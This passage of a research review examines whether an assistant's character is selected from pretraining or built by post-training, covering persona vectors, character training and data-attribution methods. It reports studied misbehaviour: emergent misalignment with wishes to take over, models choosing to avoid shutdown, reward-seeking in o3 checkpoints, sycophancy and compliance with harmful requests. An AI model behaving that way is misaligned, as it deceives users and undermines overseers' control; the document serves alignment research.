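The reverse experiment made different models more alike. After the Llama and Gemma base models underwent SFT on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy in distinguishing them fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This is stronger causal evidence than researchers have for any single word or punctuation mark in this section, but it concerns style as a whole. The experiments also ended at SFT, so they don't show how much of the style learned from ChatGPT would remain after DPO or reinforcement learning.

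## Is the assistant's character chosen from pretraining or built afterwards?

Pretraining text contains many characters, from saints to internet trolls, and a base model can write in the voice of most of them. Post-training may only have to pick one of them, or it may build a character unlike that of any human author or fictional robot.

The evidence so far suggests that the assistant's character is partly chosen from pretraining and partly built afterwards. Models learn to represent traits such as malice and flattery very early in pretraining, and vectors for those traits still work in the finished assistant. But post-training strongly influences which traits users see, and has pushed models with similar base versions in opposite directions. The biggest open question is whether very large amounts of reinforcement learning create dispositions that no pretrained character had.

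### Post-training as casting

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, named an idea that several earlier writers had proposed. To predict text well, a base model has to keep track of what the people in the text believe and want. It comes to resemble an author who can write a huge cast of characters, or personas. Post-training draws out one of them, the Assistant, and refines its temperament, beliefs and preferences. On this account, users talk to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

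To predict what a training example will teach, the theory asks what sort of character would give that answer. In its strictest form, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. If $k$ is a character, $x$ a prompt and $y$ the answer in the training data, then

$$P(k \mid x, y) \propto P(k)\, P(y \mid x, k)$$

Each training example multiplies the odds between two characters by the ratio of their chances of giving the answer in that example. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is a malicious programmer rather than a conscientious one start at 1 to 1,000, and the malicious one is twice as likely to write each of ten insecure programs. Training on all ten multiplies the odds by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which makes the two characters about equally likely.

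This could explain emergent misalignment, in which models that learn to write insecure code for simple programming tasks also express a wish to harm people or take over the world. The effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Both programmers would then write it, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. In another experiment, a model that had learned to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

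Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian version is probably too strong. A more serious problem is that nobody has measured the likelihoods, so people can adjust the theory to fit the result. Most insecure code probably comes from careless programmers. If a careless programmer is as likely as a malicious one to write the training examples, and careless programmers are far more common, fine-tuning should produce a sloppy assistant rather than a malicious one. That result would also have seemed to support the theory. The bird-name result is harder to dismiss, because few modern writers use those names. Predictions published before an experiment would be more convincing than either case.

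*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters changed the assistant's own traits, apparently because traits spread to it from characters it resembles. This result fits the general idea better than it fits the Bayesian formula, because the stories contain no direct evidence about what the assistant is like.

### Human habits and shared representations

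Assistants sometimes write as though they were people. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running some vending machines, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues argue that the network draws on human characters when it writes the Assistant. The vending machine case is the better example, because people usually write "our ancestors" when discussing evolution, and a model could copy the phrase without modelling a character.

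They also began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that answer, but paperclips are common in stories about dangerous AI. Because the prompt called for a secret goal, the result shows what the model draws on when it has to supply an answer, and isn't evidence that Claude has such a goal.

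Evidence from inside the networks is harder to dismiss as an effect of wording. Researchers studying emergent misalignment in GPT-4o found a feature (a recurring pattern of internal activity) that controlled much of the bad behaviour. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Tools that break a base model's activity into features usually still work after post-training, and in one study, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. These new features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions, so even a small number could matter for character. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that current tools may be better at finding features that survive from pretraining than at finding new ones.

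### What reinforcement learning might add

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour comes from the Assistant character. The network might be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. It might instead be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. People online draw this agent as a masked monster called a shoggoth.

Post-training might also do something between these two and build a simple switch between characters. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to answer those questions as Bob, who doesn't know. Users would be deceived in both cases, but in the second neither character is dishonest, so studying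 the characters would not reveal the deception.

Informal tests on Claude give some support to different views. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a cat poem with no chat formatting around it, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook, much as a base model might. If the network had strong aims of its own, they might have shown up here, but they didn't.

In another test, a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across 50 versions that varied the tasks and which side of the coin went with each, the model gave a higher probability to the side that led to the task it preferred, while its base model stayed near 50%. Post-training had therefore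 changed how the network predicts a coin toss in the user's turn. Either the Assistant's preferences had affected the network's predictions of other text, or the network had acquired preferences itself.

The main objection to the theory concerns reinforcement learning. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that reasoning models outperform larger, older models because they do something other than simulate a persona, so theories about personas don't automatically apply to them. The post concedes that Claude has kept a somewhat similar persona through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary of the theory, also raises the concern that longer and more intensive post-training could make models less persona-like.

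The objection has force because reinforcement learning rewards results regardless of whether any plausible author would have written them. Suppose a strange habit appears in 1 in 10,000 answers and slightly improves the score, so that each training step raises its odds by 1%. After 1,000 steps, its odds have grown about 21,000-fold, and it appears in roughly two-thirds of answers. The theory would rule out little if its defenders called this the selection of a very rare character, because any behaviour with a trace of probability could then count as a character.

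Research on how much post-training can teach is mixed. One group found that language models struggle to learn ciphers that were rare in pretraining, while another found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to learn to solve them from scratch. Marks and colleagues say, only as an impression, that their theory didn't become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew a lot. They also point out that the pretraining data of later models includes text about earlier chatbots. A disposition that one model acquired through reinforcement learning could therefore become part of a character that the next model learns in pretraining.

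### How a persona vector works

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that raises or lowers the expression of one trait. Researchers first extracted such vectors from chat models, using system prompts that, for example, told the model to be evil. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to base models, which don't follow system prompts.

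They gave the model a description of a man named Alex, who was malicious in one version and kind in the other. Then came the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and the model wrote what happened next. A judge model scored each continuation for evil and for coherence, and the researchers kept those that passed on both. They averaged the activations at one layer of the network over the words the model had written, and subtracted one average from the other:

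$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{kind}}$$

Whatever the two sets of continuations have in common, such as wallets and English grammar, mostly cancels out. To steer a model, the researchers add the vector to its activations $h$ at that layer as it writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical length of the activations and $c$ sets the strength, so with $c = 0.2$ the push is a fifth as long as a typical activation.

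Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated this at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently. Humour took much longer and was still weak at the end of pretraining.

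Vectors from very early checkpoints also steered the finished Instruct model, although later ones tended to work better. So a direction taken from a barely trained model's stories about Alex still affects how the assistant answers users. The vectors did change during pretraining, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end (1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one).

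The researchers' results don't fully support their conclusion that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. When they elicited evil through descriptions, dialogues and stories, the three resulting vectors had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet all three made the model more evil. If several different directions can produce a trait, the fact that one of them survives post-training doesn't show that the assistant's traits are built on it. Early vectors for evil also had almost no effect on the finished version of Apertus 8B, a multilingual model on which the researchers repeated the study.

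### Steerable towards a trait, but without it by default

The same researchers steered Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. SFT weakened the vector's effect only for impoliteness, which makes sense if the example answers were polite. Evil and sycophancy became easier to bring out after SFT and harder after DPO, while RLVR made little further difference. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the rise at SFT occurred because vectors are easier to extract from tuned models. But they saw a rise for evil even with vectors extracted from the base model, so easier extraction can't fully explain it.

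None of this shows how evil or sycophantic the model is when left alone. The measure is a difference:

$$\Delta = \text{score with steering} - \text{score without steering}$$

The Olmo 3 base model scored 1.5 out of 100 for evil without steering, and steering added about 11 points. The model could represent evil well enough for the steering vector to work, but it rarely wrote anything evil in response to neutral prompts. A model can therefore represent a trait without tending to show it.

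The distinction helps explain an apparent contradiction about sycophancy. DPO weakened the sycophancy vector in Olmo 3, but Blank and colleagues found that it made the model much more likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. For example, a model might score 10 for sycophancy without steering and 50 with it before DPO, then 30 and 50 afterwards. Steering would then add 20 points instead of 40, even though the model had become three times as sycophantic by default.

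The published results for each stage give only the differences, so the actual scores may not have moved this way. The two studies also tested different behaviour. The steering study used a vector based on a people-pleasing Alex and scored answers to single neutral questions, without anyone challenging those answers. So DPO could make a model both harder to steer into flattery and quicker to back down. Steering the SFT and DPO checkpoints during Blank and colleagues' challenges, and publishing the raw rates, would show which explanation is right.

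### Where the assistant sits in the cast

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits in *The Assistant Axis*. They had tuned versions of Gemma 2, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 play 275 roles while answering the same 240 questions. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

In all three models, the main direction ran from figures such as bards, ghosts and tricksters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles fell in nearly the same order in each model, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant sat about 3% of the way in from the professional end, but much closer to the middle on the other main directions.

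The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's average activations minus the average over all the roles. Steering away from the assistant made models stop identifying as language models. For example, Qwen3 claimed to have been born in São Paulo when playing an economist. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

Lu and colleagues took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and used it to steer the base models, to see what it meant before post-training. When steered towards the assistant, the base models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive work such as therapy or consulting, and less often with a religious purpose. They also described themselves as friendlier and more helpful. The researchers conclude that the Assistant mostly derives from helpful human characters, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

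Marks and colleagues cite this as showing that the same axis exists in base models, but the experiment supports a narrower claim, because the axis came from tuned models. Lu and colleagues mapped the characters in Gemma's base model by having it read the tuned model's answers, and the result was nearly identical to the tuned model's map. A base model therefore tells these characters apart in much the same way when it reads them, but it might arrange them differently in its own writing.

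Post-training doesn't hold the model firmly in the assistant character. In simulated conversations about coding, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis, but they drifted away when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position. The assistant's character may therefore seem stable partly because users usually ask for ordinary things.

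### Emotional tone diverges after pretraining

Google's Gemma models can appear distressed under criticism. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. A judge model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. By the eighth turn, over 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B had reached at least 5, compared with below 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Its frustrated replies ranged from self-reproach to incoherent pleading.

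To compare base and tuned models, the researchers took 20 of Gemma's distressed replies, cut them off partway and had another model paraphrase the openings. The base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo each continued them 50 times. The base models were broadly similar. On ordinary text questions, high frustration appeared in 14% of continuations by OLMo's base model, 8% by Gemma's and 5% by Qwen's. Post-training then made Gemma more distressed and the other two calmer. When the openings were still neutral, high frustration appeared in 2% of continuations by Gemma's base model, 6% by its tuned version and none by the tuned Qwen and OLMo models.

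So the difference between these families arises after pretraining, but the comparison can't show at which stage. Soligo and colleagues had no intermediate checkpoints for Gemma, and they suggest studying what in OLMo's training suppresses distress.

Pretraining seems to supply the ability to recognise emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a network's activations) to detect emotional content, and they worked as well on base models as on tuned ones. This fits the idea that pretraining produces a cast of characters with feelings, but it couldn't have predicted which assistant would be anxious.

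Training Gemma with DPO on just 280 pairs of replies cut its high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests. Each pair set a calm reply to a number puzzle against a frustrated one, but the effect extended to tests about other subjects. SFT on 650 calm replies didn't help. This is another case where the contrast between two answers taught a trait that good examples alone did not.

The training didn't remove the capacity for distress. When the researchers had the calmed model continue from the middle of an extreme breakdown, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated, about the same as for the base model. DPO changed how the character normally reacts but left the old reaction available, much as a model can remain steerable towards a trait it no longer shows.

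### Setting a character deliberately

Anthropic has trained its models for character since Claude 3 in 2024. The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and compares answers using written principles. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* reports that in late 2025, Claude models began describing a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced, and a researcher extracted long passages of it from a model. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in supervised training. The soul document explains who Claude should be and why, while Anthropic's 2022 constitution was a list of principles to sample during training.

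Marks and colleagues describe Claude's current constitution as partly an attempt to create a new archetype, which post-training can then draw out. This seems realistic, since models can learn about the Assistant from plain statements. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model responded in German, though it had seen no examples of this behavior. Anthropic has also trained models on stories about admirable AIs in a separate midtraining phase. If developers write the character and add it to the training text themselves, it becomes hard to distinguish choosing a character from building one.

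Anthropic has not published the effects of its own steps, but an open version of the method exists. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave 11 characters, from poetic to malevolent, to small tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each character, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model with these statements in its prompt wrote the chosen answers for DPO, and the model in training wrote the rejected ones without the statements. After DPO, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, which became the training examples for a round of SFT.

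To test how robust the trained character was, the researchers had the original model answer a question as usual. The user then said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. The table shows how well a classifier could recognise the intended character in that reply, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Model | After DPO | After DPO and SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
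| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The second round clearly helped, but the design can't separate the effect of SFT on reflections from that of longer training. Further DPO on the same character would have been a useful control.

Maiya and colleagues also measured which of about 150 traits each model preferred to adopt. Before the training, "anxious" ranked first for Gemma in one version of the test, which fits with the distress in the larger Gemma model. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before the training and rose to 0.87 after training on a loving character. The same model was both the teacher and the judge of these traits, which may exaggerate the agreement. Even so, a late and fairly small round of training seems able to override much of the character that earlier stages gave three different assistants.

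This is only weak evidence against the persona selection model, because pretraining text contains many loving, sarcastic and malevolent speakers. A better test would use a character whose traits almost never occur together in human writing. If training a model to adopt that character took far more training than an equally detailed but familiar one, that would suggest post-training selects characters learned in pretraining.

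### Adding better role models to pretraining

If the Assistant draws on the AIs that appear in pretraining text, changing that text should change its behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

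The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting shutdown or avoiding it. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the first set of questions but were not written for the second.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
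|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The first column slightly overstates how well the method works, because each question had nearly 3,000 documents about situations like it. The second is more impressive, because the good examples worked just as well on questions they didn't target. The bad examples had no effect on those questions, perhaps because the web already contains so many stories about dangerous AI that a few more make little difference.

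All four models then went through SFT and DPO based on Olmo 3's recipe. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good role models chose the bad action 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%. The gap on matching questions fell from 36 points to 25, so about 70% of it remained, although the base models had a different prompt. Post-training improved the ordinary model but slightly worsened the one with good role models when tested without that system prompt. Tice and colleagues blame the safety examples in the post-training data, which mostly concern misuse by people rather than AIs that deceive or seek power.

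After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs behaved better than the ordinary model. A simple version of the persona theory predicts the reverse. Marks and colleagues cite the study as finding that bad role models lead to worse finished assistants, but that happened only when the documents came late in base training. One possible explanation is that early exposure gives a model a clear representation of bad behaviour, which post-training can then suppress more easily.

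Documents about well-behaved AIs don't have to come early in training either. Finished models trained on them throughout pretraining chose the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in a short extra stage, about the last 1% of base training. The extra stage used about a tenth as much synthetic text, so developers could add it to an existing base model with little extra training. But the documents didn't protect against emergent misalignment. The researchers also stopped at DPO, so their result doesn't cover the long reinforcement learning that worries critics of the persona theory.

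## What experiment would show that a stage caused a trait?

Much of the evidence so far comes from comparing successive checkpoints of one model. A taste that appears between the SFT and DPO checkpoints may depend on SFT as well as DPO, because the same DPO training might have done little to a different starting model. Unlike a series of checkpoints, an ablation removes one part of training, keeps the rest the same and compares the end results.

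Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage $S$ as

$$\tau_S = \gamma(\theta) - \gamma(\theta_{-S})$$

where $\gamma$ measures the trait, $\theta$ is the finished model, and $\theta_{-S}$ is a model that went through every stage except $S$. For the last stage, the previous checkpoint already is that second model, so comparing the two does give the effect. For any earlier stage, the second model doesn't exist until somebody trains it.

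### How the order changes the credit

Here is an invented example. It shows how often a trait occurs in the outputs of four models that share a base.

| | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | 10% | 20% |
| With SFT | 30% | 70% |

In the usual order, SFT raises the trait from 10% to 30% and DPO raises it to 70%, so SFT gets 20 points of credit and DPO gets 40. If DPO comes first, it gets 10 points and SFT gets 50. Averaging the two orders gives SFT 35 points and DPO 25, which reverses their ranking from the usual order.

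The credit moves around because the stages do more together than separately. SFT alone adds 20 points and DPO alone adds 10, but the two together add 60. The interaction is the remainder:

$$70 - 30 - 20 + 10 = 30$$

Averaging gives each stage half of those 30 points, which is a fair convention but not a fact about the model. Skipping each stage in turn counts the 30 points twice. The trait ends up 50 points lower without SFT and 40 points lower without DPO. These drops add up to 90 points, although the trait only rose by 60.

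Some of the interaction may come from measuring in percentage points. SFT alone multiplies the odds of the trait by about 3.9, and DPO alone multiplies them by 2.25. If these two factors multiplied, the finished model would show the trait 49% of the time, compared with 40% if the percentage-point increases added. The other 21 points of the interaction need a different explanation. Perhaps SFT taught the model to talk about itself, which gave DPO something to strengthen.

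### Designs that do better

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Skip a stage | Whether the finished model's trait depends on that stage | Which part of the stage matters |
| Swap the order | Whether a stage's effect depends on what came before | Which order gives the "true" effect |
| Keep the method, change the data | Whether the data matters | Which difference between the datasets matters |
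| Keep the data, change the method | Whether the training method matters | Much, if learning rates or other settings also differ |
| Plant examples at measured doses | How much data is enough to produce the trait | Whether the real data did so |
| Remove suspected data and retrain | Whether the trait depends on those examples | Whether they would have been enough by themselves |
| Repeat with new random seeds | How much results vary by chance | Any cause, without one of the other designs |

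Skipping stages fills in the missing cells of the invented table. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compares SFT alone, DPO alone and SFT followed by DPO, but it tests paraphrase detection and text generation, not tastes. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which kept most of the base model's variety, skip both SFT and DPO.

The results of skipping a stage are hard to interpret because developers build the stages to fit together. A base model that skips SFT may not answer questions, so a low score after DPO alone could mean either that the model lacks the trait or that it didn't answer. Some of Tülu 3's preference pairs contain answers from its own SFT model, so without SFT its DPO stage would have had different data. Later stages may also depend on what the skipped stage taught. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues,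 2026) notes that a model can hardly learn a trait in later training if it almost never shows that trait after SFT.

Retraining is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate the effect of skipping a stage by approximating how each update to the weights carried through the rest of training. Their estimates correlated with results from models that had actually skipped a stage, at 0.55 to 0.84 for classifying photographs of faces and 0.86 to 0.98 for detecting toxic comments. The possible error grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows the stage, so the method is least reliable for early stages such as pretraining, which are also the most expensive to repeat. The method also requires a record of the weights and optimiser settings throughout training, and it is not yet known whether it works on large models.

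Reversing two stages can change the final result as well as how much of it is attributed to each stage. *SRFT* (2025) reports that models reasoned worse when SFT came after reinforcement learning than when it came before, and that reinforcement learning left them less able to learn from SFT. Both orders end at 70% in the invented example, but in real training they may end at different totals, which would leave no single total to divide between the stages. Liu and colleagues found with their five training paths that a model's opinions also depend on the order.

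Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, kept the method but swapped the data. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on their own instruction data and on each other's, with three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases. One example is anchoring, where mentioning an irrelevant figure like 74% pulls a later estimate towards it. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

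They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. But OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the experiment shows the influence of the whole base model, not just its pretraining text. The result also doesn't apply to every trait. Sun and colleagues found that two copies of one base model became easy to tell apart by their writing style after SFT on different models' answers.

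Changing the training method while keeping the data the same is difficult because the methods need different data. SFT doesn't use rejected answers, DPO requires them, and GRPO trains the model on answers it generates itself. Liu and colleagues came close by giving all three methods the same questions and the same mix of opinions. Even with matched data, training settings can differ, as the learning rates did in Bhatia and colleagues' comparison.

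### Planting examples and taking them away

Bhalla and colleagues edited the public Olmo 3 post-training data to plant five traits, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result. For each trait, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts and made new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts. The model trained to mention goblins did so in about half of its answers to a set of benchmark tasks.

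This proves that a small share of the data can produce a conspicuous habit, but finding out how much less would have been enough requires testing several amounts. For example, Fortier and colleagues found that a model didn't pick up the habit from one sandwich metaphor but did from five to seven copies. If a trait needs 1% of the examples to take hold and the real dataset contains 0.01%, those examples probably aren't the cause.

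Researchers can also remove the data they suspect of causing a trait, but this often doesn't work. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee put the midtrained Olmo 3 7B model through a smaller-scale version of SFT, training added LoRA weights on 1% of the official data. They chose seven behaviours, including using bold type, leaning liberal, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they scored all 25,000 examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

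Only about 0.2% of the training examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of examples that looked most responsible didn't make such phrases less common in the model's answers. Removing every bold marker from the training examples didn't reduce the share of answers with bold type either. Filtering did seem to reduce mentions of ethical theories in one case, but that model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

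The scoring methods can still find a distinct group of bad examples when one exists. In a separate test, half of the training examples were risky financial advice that made the model broadly misaligned. Removing the examples that a judge model flagged cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero, while removing half of the data at random cut them only to 13.9%.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the seven behaviours were already part of an assistant character the model had learned in midtraining, and that almost any chat data brings this character out. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours, which supports this. The exception was refusal, which didn't appear until the researchers added the examples they suspected of causing it. Removing those examples also weakened refusal, so it passed both tests.

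This is good, though limited, evidence that a general assistant habit doesn't come from a few SFT examples. The low-compute model gave usable answers only 49% of the time, against 98% for the official SFT model, and filtering worked somewhat better when the researchers started from a checkpoint before midtraining. The result also may not apply to DPO. When Bhalla and colleagues dropped formatting tokens such as bold markers from the DPO data, formatting fell back towards its level before DPO. SFT may bring out a habit the model already has, and DPO may strengthen it through the contrast between preferred and rejected answers.

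Chance can hide effects of this size. Suppose the models from identical training runs differ in how often they show a trait, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a real effect of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 12 runs in each group, the standard deviation of the difference between the group averages falls to about 2 points.

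### Influence functions

Retraining the model without each example in turn would take millions of runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes datamodels, a method that needs fewer runs. It trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a regression to predict the trait from which examples each model saw. TRAK, a faster method, treats the trained model as roughly linear, compresses its gradients and averages over only a few models.

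Influence functions need just one trained model. They estimate how a behaviour $\phi$ would change if training example $m$ counted for slightly more:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_m$$

The gradient $\nabla \ell_m$ gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, so its inverse corrects for how easily the weights move in each direction. The gradient $\nabla\phi$ then converts this movement into a change in behaviour. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC.

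In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) checked such estimates by retraining 12 times on each version of the data. They took Olmo 3 7B after its SFT stage and fine-tuned it on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples made little difference. Removing the 20% with the highest estimated influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%.

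The estimates are therefore informative, but even the most influential fifth of the data was hardly necessary, because the rest had much the same effect. Scores also worked best on the model that produced them, so a researcher can't safely calculate them on a small open model and apply them to another. Influence functions also require a lot of computation. In Rosser and Lee's study, EK-FAC took about 16 GPU-hours for only 25,000 examples, and it did no better than chance on the broad habits. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that simpler scores based on probes perform about as well as influence functions at over ten times the speed.

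### Matching text against the training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones and shows the documents that contain them. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining, midtraining and post-training data. This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because the tool uses a sorted index of the text.

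The developers warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer. Match counts can also mislead when comparing stages, because post-training supplied only about 0.03% of the tokens. A stock phrase will usually have far more matches in web text even if the model learned the habit from SFT. Comparing rates per million tokens is fairer, though an SFT example probably has more effect on an assistant than a web page of the same length.

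Exact matching also misses paraphrases. In a test with computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables broke longer passages into short common fragments, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. The tool provides even less evidence about opinions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to moral judgments and found about 1% of the copied tokens in the decision itself and 86% in the reasoning before it. OLMoTrace is therefore most useful for verbal habits and nearly useless for a one-word favourite such as "oak", which matches a huge number of documents.

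### Tracing a habit to preference pairs

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, reports a more encouraging result for DPO in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. It investigated why OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests after DPO. For example, the model would refuse to write a false message about a competitor, but comply if the request also set a limit of 50 words.

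The researchers took prompts that the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied with. As with a persona vector, they averaged the difference between the SFT model's activations on the two sets of answers to get a direction for the change in behaviour. They calculated the same kind of difference for every preference pair (chosen minus rejected) and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction. When they retrained from the SFT checkpoint without the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs, the harmful behaviour fell by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78%, and removing all data from the worst four of the twenty models that had written the answers reduced it by 84%. Ranking the pairs cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a judge model.

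This is strong causal evidence, but the behaviour was easy to target because many of the highest-ranked pairs plainly contrasted compliance with refusal. Blank and colleagues did not have the same success with sycophancy in Olmo 3.

*Where do LLM values come from* makes the more general objection that every behaviour has a most influential training example, even if the dataset as a whole discourages it. After DPO, Olmo 3 became more willing to go along with a user's psychotic beliefs, and the top-ranked pair favoured compliance. But the bottom-ranked pair favoured refusal, and the scores don't explain why the model became more compliant rather than less. Predicting the change from the whole dataset before training would be a better test of understanding. The post's attempts to do this for 265 values did better than chance, partly by predicting whether the model would refuse more or less.

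### Comparing the internals of two checkpoints

Model diffing looks for what training changed inside the network. Bhalla and colleagues combined it with a prediction of what DPO would change. They broke the SFT model's activity into features, grouped related ones, and measured which groups were more active on chosen answers than on rejected ones in Olmo 3's preference data. After DPO, they compared the features in the SFT and DPO models' outputs. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes, while predictions for a particular kind of prompt accounted for 58%.

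The narrower predictions revealed habits that few people would think to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, an account of the same work, describes a model that praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics and added invented links when asked about sensitive subjects. Changing the data or the training only partly reduced both habits, so finding a habit's likely source doesn't guarantee that it can be removed.

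Diffing can also miss changes that its features don't cover. Bhalla and colleagues took their features from the model before DPO, so a pattern that DPO created from scratch might not show up. A changed feature also only describes a difference between two checkpoints. Showing that the change matters requires an intervention, such as training with that feature's contribution removed from the reward.

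### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Without the base model or the data, outsiders can run few of these experiments. They can compare releases, which sometimes rules out explanations. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 trace back to the same original pretraining run, so the difference between their favourite answers must have arisen later. But V3.2 also had further pretraining, so the comparison can't show that post-training was responsible. Outsiders can also reproduce a trait in an open model. The planted-goblin experiment showed that SFT and DPO data can create a tic like ChatGPT's, but it couldn't have shown where ChatGPT's came from. OpenAI's audit of its own rewards was much more informative about that.

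A developer with private checkpoints can go further. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what it believed its grader rewarded, even against other people's wishes. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the two. The measure was how much more often the model used the style when the grader was the one who liked it:

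$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader for, leaders against}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader against, leaders for})$$

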